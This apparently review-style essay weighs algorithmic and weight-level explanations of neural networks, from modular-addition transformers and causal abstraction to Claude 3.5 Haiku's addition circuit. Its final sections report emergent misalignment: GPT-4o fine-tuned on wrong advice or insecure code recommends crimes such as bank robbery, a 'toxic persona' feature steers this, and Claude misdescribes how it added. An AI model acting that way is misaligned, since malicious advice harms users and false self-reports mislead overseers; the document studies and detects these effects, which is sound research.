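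The account still had a gap. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They answer this question for closely related transformers that use a variant of the algorithm. Each neuron in these networks responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase, or starting point in the cycle, and the phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. If φ is the phase, the neurons' contributions are like thin rectangles whose combined area approximates the integral

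∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. Here k is already an angle, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the cosine that the algorithm needs. Each rectangle is a poor estimate by itself, but together they come close.

### What makes it true that the network runs this algorithm?

A network that stored all 12,769 sums in a table would give the same answers without adding any angles. So the claim that this network runs the algorithm must be about its internal steps as well as its answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make such claims precise using causal abstraction.

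List's map σ from lower-level to higher-level states matches up states. Causal abstraction also matches up interventions. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates each intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in some suitable set,

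τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. In words, changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

The usual test of a proposed algorithm is an interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running the network on one input while setting some internal variables to the values they would have had for another input. Suppose the network is given 60 + 70, and a researcher replaces its internal values for the first number with those from 5 + 20. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer 75, the sum of 5 and 70.

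More unusual swaps test the algorithm more severely. Suppose she leaves four frequencies alone and replaces only the frequency-35 values for the sum with those from 5 + 20. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 now scores 3.0 and 25 scores 3.4, but 41 scores 3.5, more than any other answer, so the algorithm predicts 41, which is wrong for both sums. A stored table would give no reason to expect that answer. Nanda and colleagues relied mainly on ablations, which show that the network needs a component, while a swap also tests what the component's value represents.

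Real networks seldom pass every test, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how closely an algorithm fits a network by the accuracy of its predictions over many swaps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a case where a swap affects the algorithm and the network differently, which shows that the proposed match between them is wrong.

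The variables of the algorithm need not correspond to single neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Researchers could not find a group of neurons that represented "the first pair match". They found the variable only after rotating the space of activations, so that they were looking at weighted sums of neurons' activations. The cosines and sines in the addition network are also weighted sums of activations.

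*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, however complicated, almost any large enough network that solves a task counts as running almost any algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues suggest insisting on simple translations when we want to predict what a network will do with new inputs. The translation for the addition network is simple, since the same ten weighted sums work for every input.

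### Why is it right about sums it never saw?

The algorithm explains why the network answers 17 to 60 + 70, even if that sum was not in its training data. The network adds angles using trigonometric identities that hold for every pair of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. These networks ended up with quite different weights, but they run the same algorithm and are equally accurate. Once we know that a network runs the algorithm closely enough, its exact weights make no further difference to whether it is right.

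Anyone can use the weights to calculate the network's answer to 60 + 70, and a computer can do the same for the other 12,768 sums in a moment. But the resulting list of correct answers doesn't show what connects these successes, and a network that stored the answers in a table would produce the same list. The algorithm therefore has priority in explaining this connection, at least for anyone who can't survey every calculation at once and see the pattern.

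Someone has to check that the network follows the algorithm closely enough, because a few per cent of the variation in the scores does not fit it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose doing this by proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and used accounts of how these networks work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts led to tighter bounds.

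The longest and least informative proof is to run the network on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the alternative as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation. The verifier uses the explanation to determine which calculations it can skip and the weights to determine how large the errors can be. A proof about a particular network therefore needs both levels, even though the algorithm alone explains why networks of this kind are right. The length of the proof also roughly measures how much computation an explainer needs, which is one of the things explanatory priority depends on.

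Yip and colleagues used their integral to bound the error in the neuron layer without running every input. If the modulus were ten times larger, an exhaustive check would need a hundred times as many runs, but their method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They aimed to show only that the error is smaller than the signal, which is much weaker than showing that every answer is right.

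Failed proofs can be informative too. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports proofs for networks that learn a broader family of operations that includes modular addition. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out not to fit the proposed algorithm. The paper also describes a good deal of structure that earlier researchers had missed, although they had claimed to understand the networks. Small departures from the algorithm remain a major obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that these departures add up from one step to the next and have no pattern that could be used in a proof.

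### Why these five frequencies?

The algorithm works with many sets of frequencies, so it can't explain why this network uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, one uses 40, 44 and 53, and another uses 2, 9, 19 and 31. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes the frequencies in such a transformer as random and dependent on the starting weights.

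The algorithm does largely explain why the network uses five frequencies rather than one. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer to 60 + 70 would score only 0.002 higher than 25. But the algorithm doesn't explain why the network uses frequency 14 rather than 15, so which level has priority depends on the contrast being explained.

The finished weights don't answer the second question either. They contain the frequency 14 but don't record why training favoured it. The explanation has to come from the starting weights and what training did to them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. A frequency grows faster than the others if it starts out strong and its outgoing phase is close to twice its incoming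 phase. Its growth accelerates until it dominates the neuron. The paper calls this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

This explanation is lower-level, but it groups the weights into the strengths and phases of waves instead of listing them individually. Nobody would have thought to group them this way without knowing that the finished network uses waves. Knowing the algorithm thus helped researchers explain something that the algorithm itself doesn't explain.

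He and colleagues proved their result for a simplified case, with very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Their networks also have so many neurons that all 11 frequencies survive in at least some of them. The lottery therefore explains which frequency each neuron keeps, but it doesn't fully explain why a transformer keeps only five out of 56. That seems to depend partly on architecture. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer concentrated 98.5% of the strength of its number representations in five frequencies, compared with about 75% in two simpler networks. The simpler networks shared two of their main frequencies, while the transformer used a different set.

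Waves can represent modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean training must find them. For two-layer networks trained with some deliberately wrong answers, it traces the learned frequencies to statistics of the training data. If this is right, a full explanation of why a network learns particular frequencies has to include the data as well as the starting weights.

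### Why does it make a particular mistake?

He and colleagues' analysis shows how the algorithm and the weights can each contribute to a mistake, although the finished transformer makes practically none. A neuron that squares its input receives something like cos(wx) + cos(wy), where x and y are the numbers being added. The square contains 2cos(wx)cos(wy), which is useful because it includes cos(w(x + y)). But it also contains cos²(wx) and cos²(wy), which include cos(2wx) and cos(2wy) at half the strength. The network's scores therefore have a high peak at x + y and two peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 8, the high peak is at 11 and the lower ones are at 6 and 16.

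If such a network gives the wrong answer to 3 + 8, the algorithm explains why that answer is more likely to be 6 or 16 than 12. It doesn't explain why there was a mistake at all, since in the idealized network 11 always scores highest. Whether the network makes a mistake depends on how far its actual weights depart from the ideal. We therefore need both levels to explain why the network output 6. The algorithm gave 6 a high score, and an irregularity in the weights put that score above the score for 11.

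Other mistakes have nothing to do with the algorithm. Early in training, He and colleagues' network memorized sums instead of calculating them. It first learned the sums that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and got the ones that appeared in only one order wrong. Explaining why it got one training sum right and another wrong at that stage requires knowing what was in the data. An explanation that cites the algorithm would be false, because the network was not yet running it accurately.

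### Why did the skill appear suddenly?

Nanda and colleagues' network answered its training sums almost perfectly after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did badly on new sums for thousands more passes. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

From the outside, nothing much seems to happen during the long wait. To see what was going on inside, the researchers went back to saved copies of the network and calculated two new losses. One keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, and the other removes only those frequencies. The two measures divide training into three periods:

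- Until about 1,400 passes, removing the key frequencies did little harm, so the network was memorizing without them.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, even on training sums that the network had already memorized. It was gradually coming to rely on the algorithm.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorized answers faded, and the loss on new sums suddenly dropped.

The algorithm formed gradually, and the jump came when the network stopped mixing the algorithm's results with memorized answers. Nobody could have defined the measures that show this from a bare list of weights, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the algorithm uses.

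But the algorithm doesn't explain why the memorized answers faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. A network needs larger weights to store thousands of separate answers than to run the algorithm equally well, so weight decay favours the algorithm. In their experiments, the network never switched from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay or some similar pressure. The switch also required the right amount of data. With 60% or more of the sums to learn from, the network generalized straight away, as one would expect if memorizing requires larger weights with every added sum while the algorithm does not.

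*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a similar account by Varma and colleagues correctly predicted two further effects. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when researchers continue training it on too little data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious about this account because the "efficiency" it attributes to each solution is a hypothesized quantity that no one has identified as a part of the network.

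Neither level has priority in explaining the sudden jump. We need the algorithm to identify what was developing before the jump, and the size of the weights to explain why it replaced the memorized answers. The details may vary between networks. The total size of the weights fell while Nanda and colleagues' network was forming its algorithm, but in He and colleagues' network it was still rising when the loss on new sums began to drop sharply.

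Nanda and colleagues could not predict from either description when the jump would come. They knew which frequencies to track only because they had already examined the fully trained network.

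## Can different algorithms fit the same network equally well?

The angle-adding algorithm explains why Nanda and colleagues' network correctly answers sums that were not in its training data, but only if the network runs that algorithm. If a different algorithm matched the same weights equally well, we would have reason to doubt that either one was the explanation. Researchers have found several such alternatives, and some weaken the explanation much more than others.

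### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can weight the two input numbers differently depending on what they are. In another, the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right. The network with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other used a procedure they call the pizza, because it works with points inside the circle, like the toppings on a pizza.

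The pizza algorithm takes an average and then doubles it. On a clock face, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives the right sum, 4. The point midway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on a clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on one straight line through the centre, from 2 to 8, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. Neurons can do this with absolute values. If t is the direction of the midpoint, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which doubles the angle and gives the same result for opposite directions.

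This method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The same weakness appears in the scores that the algorithms give a candidate answer c on one circle:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. The pizza network's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 10 + 36, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.90 in total, compared with 3 for 10 + 10. The clock would give the right answer a score of 3 for both sums.

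The answers alone don't show which algorithm each network uses, so Zhong and colleagues looked inside. The clock multiplies the coordinates of one number's point by those of the other's, so moving the first point slightly affects the scores differently from moving the second. The pizza adds the two points first, so both movements have the same effect. Gradient symmetricity measures the average similarity of the two effects, and is 100% when they always point the same way. Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart with how much it varies among all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, where the distance between the numbers largely determines the score.

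| Measurement | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in place | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers also isolated each of the pizza network's main circles and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have accepted the wrong algorithm because it fit fairly well.

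In this case the low-level facts determine which algorithm each network runs. This only slightly weakens the case for algorithmic priority, because evidence for an explanation need not be part of the explanation. For example, a detective may need fingerprints to establish who broke a window, even though the fingerprints don't explain why it broke.

The low-level facts have priority in explaining why a network learns one algorithm rather than the other. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between two extremes and found a sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock, which came at a higher strength in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with clocks on some circles and pizzas on others. Correct answers alone are poor evidence for the clock, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers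 in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### 45,000 readings of one small network

The clock and pizza algorithms came from different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of a single network, which they kept small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

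Méloux and colleagues tested the two common strategies in interpretability research. One is to find the relevant part of the network, called a circuit, and then interpret it. They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, requiring each neuron's reading to be consistent with those of the neurons that feed into it. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

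The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. The researchers tried only two algorithms but found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

We can read the same neuron as computing either of two functions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5.

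The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

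These numbers make the threat to algorithmic explanation look somewhat greater than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but an algorithm that fits in two places can still explain the output. XOR is also unusually easy to match because, apart from a little noise, it has only four possible inputs and two possible outputs, far fewer than the addition network. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that harder tasks reduce the number of readings, which fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

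Two different algorithms can fit one network perfectly, and this is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone asks why the network outputs 0 when both inputs are 1. One answer is that it detects that at least one input is 1, but also that both are. The other is that it checks for an input that is 1 while the other is 0, and finds none. If both algorithms pass every test, the tests give no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help much either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

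### Almost any algorithm, with a free choice of map

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons or small groups of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when researchers can first transform the activations in any reversible way they like. Its theorem, that such a transformation can match a network to any algorithm for its task, has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as sentences can.
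2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a large network. Under the second condition, a layer's activations determine the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from them. Under the third, when someone changes that variable, the map can translate the change into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

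The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore also reports experiments with language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million weights. The task is to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

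The researchers trained a separate reversible network as the map. They used it to translate Pythia's activations, swapped the part that was supposed to hold the variable, and translated the result back. With this map, the algorithm correctly predicted the effect of every swap in untrained models, whose weights were still random. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though less well, and neither had learned the task. So in practice a match is possible even without the fifth condition.

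A network with random weights can't compute who received the mango. The map learned to do that during its own training, and the random network only supplied activations from which the map could recover the sentence. A perfect score on the swaps was therefore evidence about the map rather than about Pythia.

Geiger and colleagues give a much smaller example of a questionable map. Their task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One device checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. A second device calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and also records whether the first pair matches but never uses that record. No component of the second device checks the second pair, but one can calculate whether that pair matches from the final answer and the unused record, because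 it matches exactly when the two agree. This calculation is reversible, so it provides a map under which the second device runs the first device's algorithm. The interventions also correspond, but some single changes to the algorithm require several simultaneous changes to the device.

### Does a rock compute?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar worry about computers and minds. They argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary objects implement all sorts of computations. A rock, for example, changes slightly from one second to the next. If we list its successive states beside those of a calculator working out 7 + 5, the table is a mapping under which the rock adds 7 and 5.

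The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations among them. The rock fails this test because nobody can enter 7 + 6 into it and get 13. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, and many philosophers expected a requirement of this kind to solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument because its maps also satisfy the causal requirement.

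Neural networks are still in a better position than rocks, because the theorem applies only to networks that solve the task. It doesn't imply that a network for adding also plays chess. But it does trivialize claims about how a network gets its answers, and algorithmic explanations depend on those claims.

### Limiting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Researchers usually require linear ones, which can rotate the space of activations but are much less able to do the task themselves. The largest Pythia model tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an elaborate map gave near-perfect matches at every stage, including before training. The success of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. We should expect this if linear maps mostly detect something in the network and elaborate ones mostly add something to it. However,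 linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task.

It is also hard to say why a network should store its variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that represent a symbol's position by the size of a vector. A linear map can't separate that position from the symbol itself. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the better record of linear maps as a reason to favour them, but only as an intuition that its authors can't turn into a formal argument. A claim that a network runs an algorithm therefore depends partly on which maps the researcher allows, much as a claim about proportionality depends on the chosen alternatives.

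Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. Suppose this neuron's activation is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and the activations that control the verb add up to −0.5 for both. Suppose the model writes "are" whenever this sum is positive.

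A researcher rotates the two axes by 45° and treats the sum of the two numbers as a single variable. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. The researcher replaces the sum in the man's sentence with the woman's and keeps the difference between the two numbers fixed, which raises each number by 1. The number that controls the verb goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect in the unedited model.

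This toy algorithm would fail a full set of tests, because the unedited model still writes "is" after "the woman". But Sutter and colleagues also report using a standard search method, restricted to linear maps, to find such "parasite features" in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that an algorithm must predict the effects of swaps to describe what the network does, but that predicting them is not sufficient.

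Other recent work restricts the maps further or requires more of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks using linear maps that can't magnify activations, but accepts that more than one map may connect a given network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

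This reply implies that swaps alone cannot confirm an algorithm. Researchers also need evidence that the network connects the parts that the map connects. Nanda and colleagues had some evidence of this kind, because they read the frequencies off the weights and removed the corresponding signals without using a trained map. The algorithm can still have priority as an explanation once lower-level evidence has confirmed it.

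### Testing the algorithm on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues would judge a proposed algorithm partly by whether it helps predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs are alike when one pair consists of shapes and the other of smiling or frowning faces. If she does this by checking each pair for sameness and comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever state she used to compare the faces didn't represent sameness in general.

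At least some of the contrived maps do poorly on this test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that a learned map had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls within a range might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

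Geiger and colleagues don't treat this as part of the definition of running an algorithm. They are inclined to say that a network runs any algorithm that some map connects to it, since people can use even a complicated map to control the network's output. They suggest that the theorem could therefore count as good news, but add that the required interventions may be too complex for anyone to carry out. Prediction matters when we want the algorithm to explain unobserved behaviour.

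This seems too generous if the aim is explanatory priority. If the map is contrived, someone who knows the algorithm still can't predict what the network will do with a new name. She has to go back to the activations, so the lower level adds something the algorithm leaves out. Such an algorithm therefore lacks priority, even if we say the network runs it.

Requiring good predictions also means that an algorithm has priority only for the range of cases it predicts well. An algorithm might explain a model's answers about prices in dollars and lira but not in a currency the model has rarely encountered. This is a minor drawback, since the explanandum had to specify a range of cases anyway.

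A more serious limitation is that testing new inputs doesn't always distinguish algorithms that really differ. The clock and pizza algorithms both give the right answer to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, so Zhong and colleagues could distinguish them only by looking at scores and internal responses. The problem is worse for the XOR network, which has no new inputs to try.

### Accepting more than one algorithm

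A third reply is that several algorithmic descriptions of one network can be true at once. Geiger and colleagues note that computer scientists already describe programs this way. Gradient descent is a general method for training a network, Adam is a more specific version of it, and a particular piece of Python code that implements Adam is more specific still, so someone who runs the code is running all three.

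McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are related in this way, as versions of a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds when the sum is in a particular group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Different frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number the groups share.

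This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the network is a clock or a pizza. Squaring the modulus should therefore roughly double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. In their mathematics, they assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, and they checked this assumption across many networks.

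If they are right, the abstract algorithm is multiply realizable, and the clock and pizza algorithms are two of its realizers. Which description has priority again depends on the contrast. The abstract algorithm is enough to explain why both kinds of network get their sums right, and the difference between averaging points and adding angles adds nothing to that explanation. But we need the pizza algorithm to explain why a network gives the right answer to 10 + 36 a much lower score than the right answer to 10 + 10. This pluralism barely weakens the claim that algorithmic descriptions have priority, though it means giving up the assumption that there is a single algorithm.

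Accepting both algorithms as explanations is harder when neither is a more detailed version of the other. Méloux and colleagues observe that pluralists in the philosophy of science usually have in mind explanations that serve different purposes or leave out different amounts of detail. They held purpose and level of detail fixed and still found competing explanations. They compare these to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

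One could take a practical view and accept any algorithm that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Wu and colleagues defended a method for finding algorithms partly on these grounds, after Makelov and colleagues objected that the method could work through pathways that are normally inactive. This defence is reasonable if the goal is control. But someone who says the XOR network output 0 because it found two 1s is making a claim about what happened inside it, and the practical view gives no reason to believe that claim over its rival. Under either algorithm, the network computes XOR, which anyone could have learned from its outputs.

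## Which level best explains what a large language model does?

Nobody has explained a deployed language model in as much detail as Nanda and colleagues explained their small addition network. A deployed model performs thousands of tasks, probably by many different procedures, so researchers explain one behaviour at a time. In 2025 they got unusually far in explaining how a model adds two numbers and how training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

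### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most of its neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a "replacement model" that uses 30 million units called features to approximate the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer, then grouped related features by hand.

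For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways. One estimates the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. One of its features responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and this feature activates another for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within about 5 of the correct sum.

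When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again and found the same two pathways, so the model had given a false algorithmic description of its own computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

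Both methods give 95, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them, but an intervention could. Suppose a researcher replaces the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "2 and 1" and leaves the rough estimate alone. By the school method, the last digit would be 3 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. If the two-pathway description is right, the answer should end in 3 and be close to 92, which makes it 93.

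Lindsey and colleagues did a similar swap in a setting that doesn't look like arithmetic. The "6 and 9" feature was also active while the model read a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit. It doesn't test the claim about carrying, since 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

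As with the small addition network, the algorithmic description connects successes that would otherwise seem unrelated. The same step helps the model complete sums, citations, tables of costs and records of astronomical observations. But nobody yet knows how the model recognizes that a citation requires addition.

The account of 36 + 59 has gaps too. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the researchers make up the difference with error terms they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. They checked their main conclusions by intervening on Claude itself, but they say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. If Claude got some other sum wrong, the cause could easily be in the part the method missed.

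### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions paired with wrong answers. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, while the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work.

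One explanation is that the model has adopted a persona, a consistent character of the kind it learned to imitate from human writing. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave in other situations. For example, someone who repeatedly gives dangerous advice about car brakes would probably also be unscrupulous about money.

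The other explanation is in terms of features. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activations. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and other morally dubious characters.

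Raising this feature in the original GPT-4o increased its misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. Lowering it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but it worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. Whether raising or lowering the feature, the researchers chose strengths that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

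They also measured particular kinds of bad behaviour, using a wider set of questions.

| Model | Misaligned overall | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with "toxic persona" raised | 57% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with "sarcasm/satire" raised | 38% | 43% | 22% |
| Eight models fine-tuned on wrong advice | 56–71% | 83–96% | 61–92% |
| Model fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 14% | 12% |

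The toxic persona feature produces about as much misalignment overall as training on wrong advice does, but none of the factual errors, even though the training taught the model to give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. So the toxic persona feature explains a model's recommendations of crimes well but its factual errors poorly.

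### What does each explanation predict?

The persona explanation lets people predict untested behaviour without looking inside the model. It also suggests that different kinds of wrong advice should produce different characters, and Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor, tended to activate features for sarcasm, as if the character were joking. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement, and the models trained on it gave fewer absurd answers, so they sound more like a plausible liar.

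Further evidence comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy persona". This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a model's description of itself can be wrong, as Claude's description of how it added was.

Features can reveal a change in a model before its behaviour does. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the model scored 0% for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

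They can also show that a persona explanation is wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, such as harmless computer code, also led to some misaligned answers. But the toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, and misalignment was below 1% in the versions that remained coherent. The researchers think this training mostly made the models garble their answers, and some of the garbled answers happened to sound malicious.

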